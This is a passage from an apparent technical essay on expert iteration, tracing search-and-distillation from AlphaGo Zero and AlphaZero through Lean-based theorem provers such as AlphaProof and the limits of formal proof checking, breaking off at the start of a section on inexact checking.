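Distillation from a fixed teacher, such as Stockfish in the chess experiments, stops helping once the student has learnt all it can from that teacher. In expert iteration, the teacher (the "expert") improves too, because its search uses the latest student (the "apprentice"). The gain from each round depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice, and on how much of that extra strength the next apprentice acquires.

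### The first results in Hex

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on a 9×9 board in Hex, the game Jones later used to measure how far training can replace search. Their first expert was a basic *Monte Carlo tree search* without a neural network. It plays thousands of imagined games, called simulations, from the current position, favoring moves that have done well so far. When a simulation goes beyond the explored part of the game tree, it finishes the game with random moves.

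The expert was a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. A network trained on its choices in 400,000 positions, playing without any search, won 87 of 162 games against it. A new search guided by this network, also running 10,000 simulations per move, won 97% of its games against the expert. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but the expert would have gained little from the extra time, since doubling its simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against its original version.

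In a longer run, later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. As premise 3 predicts, one pass through a later network produced stronger play than a full search using an earlier one. The final program, with search, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. The new program's strength had not clearly levelled off when training stopped.

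### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

DeepMind developed the same method independently for Go. Anthony and colleagues estimate that DeepMind used about 100,000 times as much training computation as they did. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network with two outputs, or "heads". Its input is the current board, the previous seven boards, and the colour of the player to move. The policy head gives p, a list of probabilities for the 361 points on the board and for passing. The value head gives v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

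To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each has three stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Evaluation.* The network evaluates the new position once, giving its value and the probabilities of the moves that follow.
3. *Backup.* The program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path, and adds one to each move's visit count.

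Q(s, a) is the average value from all the simulations that have passed through move a in position s. U(s, a) is a bonus for moves that the network recommends and the search has seldom tried:

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P is the probability from the policy head, N is the visit count and c is a constant. Each visit to a move lowers its bonus, so the search keeps visiting a move only if its Q is high.

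In the earlier example, the search visited three moves 70, 20 and 10 times, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With c = 1, their bonuses after these 100 visits are about 0.03, 0.24 and 0.27. If their Q values are 0.50, 0.28 and 0.24, the totals are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the next simulation follows the first move. The search has given most of its visits to the move to which the network gave the lowest probability, because that move kept leading to good positions.

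When the simulations end, the program turns the visit counts into search probabilities, with π(a) proportional to N(a)^(1/τ). At τ = 1, the probabilities equal the shares of the visits, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A smaller τ makes the most visited move more likely, and at τ = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. In training games, AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves, to reach a variety of positions, and then almost always played the most visited move.

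The full set of visit shares is a better training target than the chosen move alone. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that networks trained on either target were about equally bad at predicting the search's chosen move, with error rates of 47.7% for visit shares and 47.0% for chosen moves. But the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Training on visit shares penalises the network less for confusing two moves of similar strength, so training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

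### Self-play and the loss

AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights and plays both sides of every training game, searching before each move. At the end, the program scores the game by the rules. Every position s from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the search probabilities π, and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move in s went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

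l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. The second is the usual cross-entropy loss for distillation, with the search probabilities π as the target. The third discourages large weights to limit overfitting, and its constant c (0.0001) is unrelated to the one in the search bonus. In the three-move example, the cross-entropy was 1.39 before training. If the network also predicted v = 0.2 and the player won, the first term would add (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, making the loss 2.03 before the weight penalty.

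The best network so far played 25,000 games per round, and training drew positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. AlphaZero, the successor program, dropped the test and updated one network continually, so the cycle can work without the test.

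### Search as a policy improvement operator

Silver and colleagues call tree search a *policy improvement operator*, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a stronger one. Each round replaces the policy p with D(I(p)), where I is improvement by search and D is distillation into the network. A *fixed point* is a policy that another round leaves unchanged, so that D(I(p)) = p. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* treats this cycle as one case of a scheme that need not involve games.

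A simplified example shows how repeated improvement approaches a fixed point. Suppose a position has two moves, one with Q = 0 and the other with Q = 1. In each round, search multiplies each move's probability by e^Q and rescales the results to sum to one. The network then learns the new probabilities exactly. If the better move starts with probability 0.30, the first round raises it to 0.30e / (0.70 + 0.30e), or about 0.54.

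| Round | Worse move (Q = 0) | Better move (Q = 1) | Gain in average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The rule is the same in every round, but the gain shrinks as the policy puts less probability on bad moves. The gain in average value equals the covariance of Q and e^Q under the old policy, divided by the average of e^Q. Because e^Q rises with Q, the gain is never negative, and it is zero only when every move the policy might play has the same Q.

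The rule is close to what AlphaGo Zero's search does. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) proved that the visit shares approximate the policy that maximises the average Q minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for distance from the network's policy. One measure of that distance gives new probabilities proportional to the old ones times e^(Q/λ), which is the rule in the example when λ = 1. AlphaGo Zero's selection formula corresponds to a slightly different measure, which would give 0.45 and 0.55 in the first round instead of 0.46 and 0.54.

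The penalty λ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, so running four times as many roughly halves it, and the search departs further from the network's move probabilities. At λ = 0.1, the probability of the better move in the example would rise from 0.30 to over 0.99 in one round.

In a real game the Q values also change, which is an important source of improvement that the example leaves out. Near the end of a game, a search can reach the actual result, and the network learns to predict it. A search from an earlier position can then use those predictions instead of searching to the end of the game. If every search looked ten moves ahead and the network learned the results perfectly, its value estimates after ten rounds could reflect play a hundred moves deep. Real training loses much of this information, but the gains that carry over from round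 to round are why a search of fixed size can keep finding improvements for many rounds.

### Moves with zero probability

In the simplified example, a move with zero probability stays at zero however good it is, because zero times e^Q is zero. A policy that always plays the worse move is therefore a fixed point too. Real networks seldom give a move exactly zero probability, but a very small probability can have almost the same effect. If P is one in a million, then after 1,600 simulations U is only 0.00004 times the constant c. An unvisited move starts with Q = 0, so if the other moves have even slightly positive Q, the search may never try it.

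AlphaGo Zero avoids this by adding random noise at the start of each search. It multiplies the network's probabilities by 0.75 and adds 0.25 times a random set of probabilities, usually concentrated on a few moves. A neglected move that receives a tenth of the noise has P = 0.025, which is enough to attract some visits. If the move turns out well, its Q will attract more. If not, its bonus falls with each visit and the search favors other moves.

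In the two-move example, suppose the better move starts at probability zero and each round mixes in 25% noise, split equally between the moves. The better move's probability rises to 0.28, 0.58 and 0.77 in the first three rounds, then levels off at about 0.92 because the noise keeps giving weight to the worse move. Exploration lets the policy leave a bad fixed point but also keeps it from settling on perfect play. In this example, removing the noise later would let the policy get arbitrarily close to perfect play.

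### When search guarantees an improvement

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy improvement as a choice of move whose expected Q is at least as high as that of the network's own policy, and shows that a sensible-looking search can fail this test. Suppose three moves have Q values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Playing from the network's policy gives an expected Q of 0.2. A search that examines only the two most probable moves and picks the better one gives an expected Q of 0, because it never examines the third move.

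AlphaGo Zero's noise doesn't guarantee improvement either, since it can make a good policy worse. Danihelka and colleagues instead choose which moves to examine by sampling according to the network's probabilities. The program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability. The move with the highest total is then an exact random sample from the network's policy. The program examines the few moves with the highest totals, adds a bonus that rises with Q to each total, and plays the move with the highest new total.

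The bonus cannot lower the expected value if the Q values are correct. Without it, the program would play exactly as the network does, and the bonus can change that choice only to a move with an equal or higher Q. In the three-move example, the best move is among two sampled moves about 49% of the time, so a program that gives Q enough weight has an expected value of about 0.49 instead of 0.2.

The guarantee matters most when the search is small compared with the number of moves. In 9×9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues found that MuZero, a version of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learnt reliably with two. In full-size Go with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version did at least as well as the original, but its advantage was not as large. Grill and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the video game Ms.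 Pac-Man, where using the exact solution instead of visit counts helped greatly with five simulations and much less with 50. A small search leaves many moves unvisited, and its visit counts are too coarse to represent small differences in preference between moves.

Even if every round improves the policy, the rounds may not lead to the best one, because the gains could shrink too quickly. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) proves convergence for a large class of improvement methods, including the Gumbel method, in decision problems with a limited number of steps. The theorem covers a single decision-maker, not two players who are both improving. A network of limited size may also be unable to represent the improved policy, in which case training settles short of it.

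### Three days and forty days of Go

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, or nearly 200 rounds of 25,000 games. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so if a game lasts 200 moves, one machine playing one game at a time would have needed about 12 years. In Bostrom's terms, the run used many parallel games to do the work quickly and then trained a single network on the results. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in DeepMind's announcement *AlphaGo Zero*, write that each round made the system only slightly stronger, so most of its final strength accumulated over many rounds.

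After 36 hours of training, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. It ran on four of Google's TPU processors, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professional moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program defeated the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught program rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred new variations of them. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

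A second run lasted about 40 days and 29 million games, with a network of 40 blocks of layers instead of 20. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Player | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

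The network alone was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using 176 graphics processors to search. Distillation had therefore given a single network evaluation roughly the strength of an earlier program that used search. Some of this strength came from better network design. In separate tests on a fixed set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

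Search still added 2,130 points to the final network's rating. Search would have added nothing at an exact fixed point of the cycle, so AlphaGo Zero finished far from one. The network may have needed more rounds, or it may have been unable to reproduce such a deep calculation in one pass. It had also trained only on shorter searches than those used in the tournament. The size of the gap is uncertain because few games between such unequal players would be informative. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against humans in the rating calculation because ratings from self-play alone were unrealistically high.

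AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master is better supported. It implies an expected score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won a separate match against Master by 89 games to 11. Master used almost the same algorithm, but it was first trained on human games and had some hand-designed features.

Search may be even more useful in training than in play. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested MuZero on 9×9 Go, video games, puzzles and simulated control tasks, and found that planning helped most by producing training targets and data. How much search helps in training compared with play probably depends on the task, since AlphaGo Zero also relied heavily on search during play.

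### Chess and shogi

The method might have suited Go particularly well. Patterns of stones mean much the same anywhere on a Go board, which fits the network's design, whereas chess pieces have different powers and pawns move in only one direction. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, therefore applied one program, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They used the same settings for all three games, except that they scaled the exploration noise to the number of legal moves. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random play, with 800 simulations per move and 700,000 training steps.

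| Game | Opponent | Steps to overtake a benchmark program | AlphaZero's final result (wins–draws–losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 300,000 (4 hours) | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 110,000 (under 2 hours) | 90–2–8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 165,000 (8 hours) | 60–0–40 |

The benchmark in the third column is the listed opponent for chess and shogi, but for Go it is AlphaGo Lee, which is weaker than the listed opponent. The times were short because 5,000 TPUs played the training games in parallel. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours.

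Training also made the search more selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero's network did far more calculation for each position and discarded most lines of play early. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match did not compare them using equal amounts of computation.

The training curves rise steeply, then stay almost flat for a long time. In chess, AlphaZero reached Stockfish's level after 300,000 training steps, with one second per move. In the final match, with one minute per move, it scored 64%, a lead of about 100 Elo points. The last 400,000 steps therefore seem to have added little, though the different time limits make this a rough comparison.

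A flat curve could mean that the cycle was approaching perfect play, but it could also reflect the many draws between strong chess players, which compress rating differences. The network's size and the number of simulations per move were also fixed, and either could have limited what another round added. In Go, the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which had a larger network and much more training, became stronger than the three-day version. DeepMind changed both at once, so the result does not show which mattered more, but the three-day version had clearly not reached the limit of the method.

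### What board games provide

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but it was given the exact rules of Go, so it could compute which moves were legal and what position each would produce. MuZero later matched or exceeded this level of performance while learning its own model of the rules, so a perfect simulator is helpful but not essential.

Each simulation also took only a quarter of a millisecond. A search of 1,600 simulations took 0.4 seconds, so the program could search before every move in millions of games. By comparison, Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős conjectures cost an average of about $330 each.

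The result of each game was certain. A scoring rule works equally well for beginners and for the strongest player in the world, so the checker did not become less reliable as the program improved. Human scoring rules are ambiguous when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so during training Silver and colleagues used a scoring system designed for computers.

Finally, self-play provided an opponent of equal strength. A beginner who loses 999 games in 1,000 to a champion learns very little from the results alone, since each carries about 0.01 bits of information, compared with one bit for a game between equals. The opponent also improves in step with the program, so the problems become harder without anyone designing them. Still, programs that learn mainly from themselves have kept surprising weaknesses in Go and in the simple game of Nim. Mathematics also has exact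 rules and definite results, but it has no opponent that automatically sets problems of the right difficulty.

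## Exact checking: search for formal proofs in mathematics

Outside games, mathematics is the best case for premise 4, which requires a reliable way to tell better answers from worse. When a statement and its proof are written in a formal language, a computer can check the proof as definitively as the rules of Go determine the winner. Several programs search for such proofs and then train on the ones they find. Their results show how much this cycle can achieve when the checker makes no mistakes, and what else the cycle needs.

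### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people write mathematics that a computer can check. These lines state and prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. Each later line is a *tactic*, a small program that changes the *state*, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove.

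| Tactic | Facts available afterwards | Goals still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, for all P and Q |
| intro P Q h | h: P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P |
| constructor | h: P ∧ Q | Q; P |
| exact h.right | h: P ∧ Q | P |
| exact h.left | h: P ∧ Q | none |

Together the tactics build a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument. In this example, it is a function that takes a proof of P paired with a proof of Q and returns the pair in reverse order. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* then checks that the term proves exactly the stated theorem. Users have to trust only the kernel, because a faulty tactic or incorrect output from a language model can waste time but cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

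Lean also lets the user write the placeholder "sorry" for a missing argument while working on the rest of the proof. A proof is complete only when no placeholder remains.

### How proving differs from playing Go

A Go player has at most 362 options at each move, but a prover can write any tactic. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) calls this an infinite action space, because a step may have to introduce a formula or lemma that appears nowhere in the state. For example, to prove that some prime is larger than n, one can take the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, which the prover has to come up with because it isn't in the statement.

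A prover also has no opponent to keep the problems at the right difficulty. It works from a fixed list of statements, and if one is far too hard, the rules don't supply an easier one to practise on.

Finally, most attempts receive no reward. A program can learn from the winner's moves in every game of Go, but a proof that lacks one step gets no more reward than one that made no progress. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024), an earlier prover, used over 20,000 days of processor time to search for proofs of the statements in one large collection. It proved or disproved 17% of them, and the number solved rose only with the logarithm of the computation used.

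### A graded set of statements

Polu and colleagues reasoned that self-play helps mainly by supplying problems of the right difficulty, and that a varied enough collection of statements could do the same. They gave a language model with 774 million parameters about 25,000 statements from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. In each round, the model searched for proofs, and the researchers trained the next model on all the proofs found so far. They also trained it to predict how short a proof of each goal would be, and used this prediction as a value estimate in the next search.

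After eight rounds of this expert iteration, a single search could prove 62.6% of unfamiliar library statements, up from 56.3%. The researchers also ran a version that kept searching but never retrained, and it proved far fewer statements with the same amount of computation. Performance on competition problems barely improved until the later rounds.

They then supplied statements of graded difficulty, including automatically generated inequalities and competition problems that people had selected and formalized. The model solved the easier ones, trained on those solutions and went on to harder ones, without seeing a human proof of them. Polu and colleagues concluded that continuous improvement in formal mathematics might require only a large enough supply of suitable statements.

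In the same year, Lample and colleagues introduced *hypertree proof search*, which handles proofs that split into several goals, as the proof above does at its second step. It solved 41.0% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, while the method of Polu and colleagues solved 36.6%.

### AlphaProof's search

Google DeepMind (2024) announced a much larger system, AlphaProof, in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full account in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof applies the AlphaZero method to Lean. A network with 3 billion parameters takes the current state as text and returns a set of tactics to try and a value estimate. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so the value estimate in effect predicts how many steps remain.

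The search chooses tactics with nearly the same Q + U formula that AlphaGo Zero uses to choose moves. If the program expects n more steps after a tactic, it sets

Q = γ^(n−1),

where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, Q would be 1 for a goal one step from completion and 0.39 for a goal ten steps away.

The program cannot list every possible tactic, so it samples a few from the network, discards those that Lean rejects, and samples more in states that the search visits often. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, every part must be proved. The program therefore rates the state by its hardest part and tends to search that part first, since progress on the others is useless if that one cannot be proved.

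Proving theorems is easier than playing Go in one respect, because AlphaProof never has to commit to a step. There is no opponent, and Lean can restore any earlier state exactly, so AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any branch.

### Eighty million problems

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. The main stage of its training needed many more statements than people had written in Lean.

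DeepMind produced the formal statements by *auto-formalization*, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal one. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the researchers trained a version of the language model Gemini on these and further examples. They then improved the model in repeated rounds. It translated problems that already had a correct formal version, AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent, and the translations it proved equivalent became training data. The final model turned about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements, with many different translations of each problem.

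Its first translation was correct for only 60% of a sample of olympiad problems, and for 33% of those in combinatorics. These errors mattered little for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that is either provable or not, and AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

A component called the matchmaker selected which statements to attempt. It favoured new statements and those the program had solved in only some recent attempts. It gave more search, up to a limit, to statements the program kept failing to solve, and lowered the priority of those it always or never solved. This selection helped keep the difficulty matched to the program's ability, as an equal opponent does in Go.

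Training used only successful proofs and disproofs. The main run took about 80,000 TPU days, or 20 days on 4,000 processors. Producing the 80 million statements, which take the place of an opponent, required more compute than the main run, about 100,000 TPU days.

Over the run, the program settled most of its statements and kept improving on unfamiliar problems. It also came to need much less search. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 simulations each, a level early versions could not reach even with far more simulations. Premises 1 to 3 therefore held in a field where the possible steps are unlimited. However, as the number of unsettled statements steadily fell, the supply of useful problems shrank.

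### Training on variants of one problem

When AlphaProof's search failed to solve a problem, it could run the whole training cycle again on that problem alone. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. The most promising variants served as starting points for more, until there were hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then trained by trying to prove or disprove them, and kept retrying the original problem until it succeeded or the budget ran out. Hubert and colleagues call this *test-time reinforcement learning*, and compare it to mathematician George Pólya's advice to solve a related, easier problem first.

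They measured both kinds of extra effort on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
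| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A 360-fold increase in search added about 11 points on each set. Training on variants added another 15 to 17 points at the largest budget, but that budget was 500 TPU days per problem. For all 258 problems, this comes to about 129,000 TPU days, more than the main training run used. This extra training produced networks tuned to particular problems, whereas the main run had improved performance on every later problem.

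With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved over 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind froze the system before the 2024 IMO and ran it on the new problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and one translation took more than a day. In a side experiment, auto-formalization succeeded on three of the five.

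Some olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these, and AlphaProof searched for up to ten minutes per candidate to try to refute the wrong ones. It eliminated 99% of them on Problem 1 and 98% on Problem 2, but only 7% on Problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

AlphaProof solved all three of these problems, including Problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing their combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave each proof full marks.

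Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants, using many processors at once, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO under the contestants' time limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, and former medallists graded them. The later model was much faster, but it worked without an exact checker. The two systems also differ in too many ways to show how much of the speed came from compressing earlier search.

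### Systems that write their own problems

AlphaProof's statements all derived from problems that people had written. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) has a model write new statements. Dong and Ma observed that expert iteration on a fixed set of statements soon levels off, because the unsolved ones yield too few correct proofs to learn from. Their model acts as both a *conjecturer*, which proposes variants of known statements, and a *prover*, which attempts to prove them. The conjecturer trains on the earlier conjectures that the prover could only just prove. As the prover gets stronger, these conjectures get harder.

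The system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of translated problems. The best earlier result from expert iteration alone was 13.1%, though the gap may also reflect other differences between the systems. The final model solved eight of 644 Putnam problems, with up to 3,200 attempts at each.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, worked out when such a process can keep going. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two if every prover of a given type is nearly as likely to prove one as the other. A conjecturer can then extend the training set by stepping at random from known theorems to linked ones.

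Under some assumptions about how provers generalize, Chen and Li show that the number of theorems the prover can handle grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that the network of theorems is well connected. Well connected means that, for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share of its members' links lead out of the set. An endlessly branching tree meets this condition, but a flat grid doesn't, because as a region of the grid grows, a smaller share of its points lie on the edge. Their theorem doesn't establish that real mathematics is more like the tree.

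A prover can also grow rapidly by learning theorems of little interest. Chen and Li point out that it could learn an endless supply of ever more complicated arithmetic problems. Dong and Ma had to filter out inelegant conjectures, and in an earlier system that learnt from scratch, the conjectures became longer instead of deeper. Chen and Li propose rewarding variety, measured by how many theorems lie within a few links of those the prover knows. This discourages a conjecturer from staying in one narrow area, but a theorem that differs from all the others can still be uninteresting.

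### Splitting a proof into lemmas

Suppose a theorem follows from five lemmas, and a prover has a 20% chance of proving each one in a single attempt. If it writes the whole proof at once, it succeeds with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,100 attempts. If it works on the lemmas separately and keeps each proof that passes the checker, it needs an average of 25 attempts at individual lemmas.

In Lean, a prover can state the lemmas, put "sorry" in place of their proofs, and check that together they imply the theorem before proving any of them. The kernel can check each part separately, so many copies of the prover can work on the parts at once without relying on one another's unchecked work. The prover must still choose the right lemmas, because a lemma can be proved correctly and still not help prove the theorem.

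Several systems from 2025 work this way. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learnt to divide theorems into smaller goals, and according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), it uses two models to combine reasoning in ordinary language with formal proof. ByteDance's Seed-Prover accumulates proved lemmas. Harmonic's Aristotle finds lemmas by reasoning in ordinary language, then searches for formal proofs of them. It reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO.

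Progress on the Putnam competition was fast. In the comparison by Hubert and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3% of the 189 older problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 competition, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also produced formal solutions to open Erdős problems.

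### OpenAI's results of 2026

The most striking mathematical results of 2026 came from OpenAI's unreleased language models, and OpenAI had only some of them checked formally. At the start of August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on open problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years and that all ten results came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry". The results included the first explicit example of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been in doubt since 1999.

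In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 copies of the model worked on it together and reached a solution after 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Lean seems to have been used here more to certify the final answer than to guide the search, whereas AlphaProof used Lean at every step.

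The largest release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad collection of results from an internal model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

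*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke down the claims four days later. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany about 156 of the problems (42%). Even if all of these were for full solutions, nearly 80 of the claimed full solutions would have no complete formal check. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, although Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

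A success rate is hard to derive from these figures. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, well below the 45% that OpenAI had claimed earlier, but the model may have solved problems whose results weren't published. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that employees chose which results to publish by how significant they seemed.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* repeats a claim that nearly all the results came from one copy of the model answering one prompt. If so, a few hours of serial reasoning were enough for many open problems, without the thousands of copies used on Navier–Stokes. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until others can run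 the model. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but not how much search it took to find the proof.

These releases also don't show that a cycle of search and distillation produced the model's ability, because they report what the model found but not how OpenAI trained it. AlphaProof is better evidence for the cycle, although its mathematical results are far more modest.

### What the kernel cannot judge

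The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A translator who forgets this might write that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers, which is false in Lean when b is larger than a. Mistakes can also make a problem too easy. If a statement assumes both x > 2 and x < 1, any conclusion follows, so the kernel will accept a proof of it.

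These errors occur even in standard tests such as miniF2F, where Hubert and colleagues had to correct problems that were disprovable or had contradictory assumptions. In training, a mistranslated statement is just another exercise, but in research it can mean that a claimed breakthrough is a proof of something else. According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Checking this match is much less work than reading the proofs, since a person need only examine the statement and the definitions it uses.

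A correct theorem may also have been proved before. In 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the problem list, did not know about.

It is even harder to check whether a theorem matters. AlphaProof's matchmaker ranked statements by "interestingness", which meant that the program sometimes solved them and sometimes did not. This is a good measure of difficulty for training, but it would rank a pointless puzzle above a central theorem if the puzzle were harder for the program to settle.

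Mathematicians also value proofs for the ideas they contain. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that experts believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learnt very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field if it were seriously rewritten. AlphaProof's reward favours short proofs, which may make some of them clearer, but a short proof can be as hard to understand as a long one.

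Finally, the kernel cannot determine which definitions are worth inventing. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, while research also involves building theories with new ones. They regard mathematical taste as an open problem. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a program that proposes and proves its own theorems. The program has rediscovered a research-level theorem, but its developers list deeper and more insightful statements as a goal for later work.

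A computer could score a new definition by measuring how much it shortens other proofs, but the score would depend on the choice of theorems. A definition that opens up a new subject may shorten no existing proof, because nobody could state the theorems it is useful for before it existed.

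## Inexact checking: training on answers that no rule can settle

A proof assistant accepts only valid proofs, but most questions have no such checker. No program can decide whether a legal argument is sound, and even good software tests miss bugs. To run the cycle on these questions, developers must train on answers accepted by an imperfect checker. Whether premise 4 holds then depends on how often the checker errs and how much error the training can tolerate.

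### The generation–verification gap

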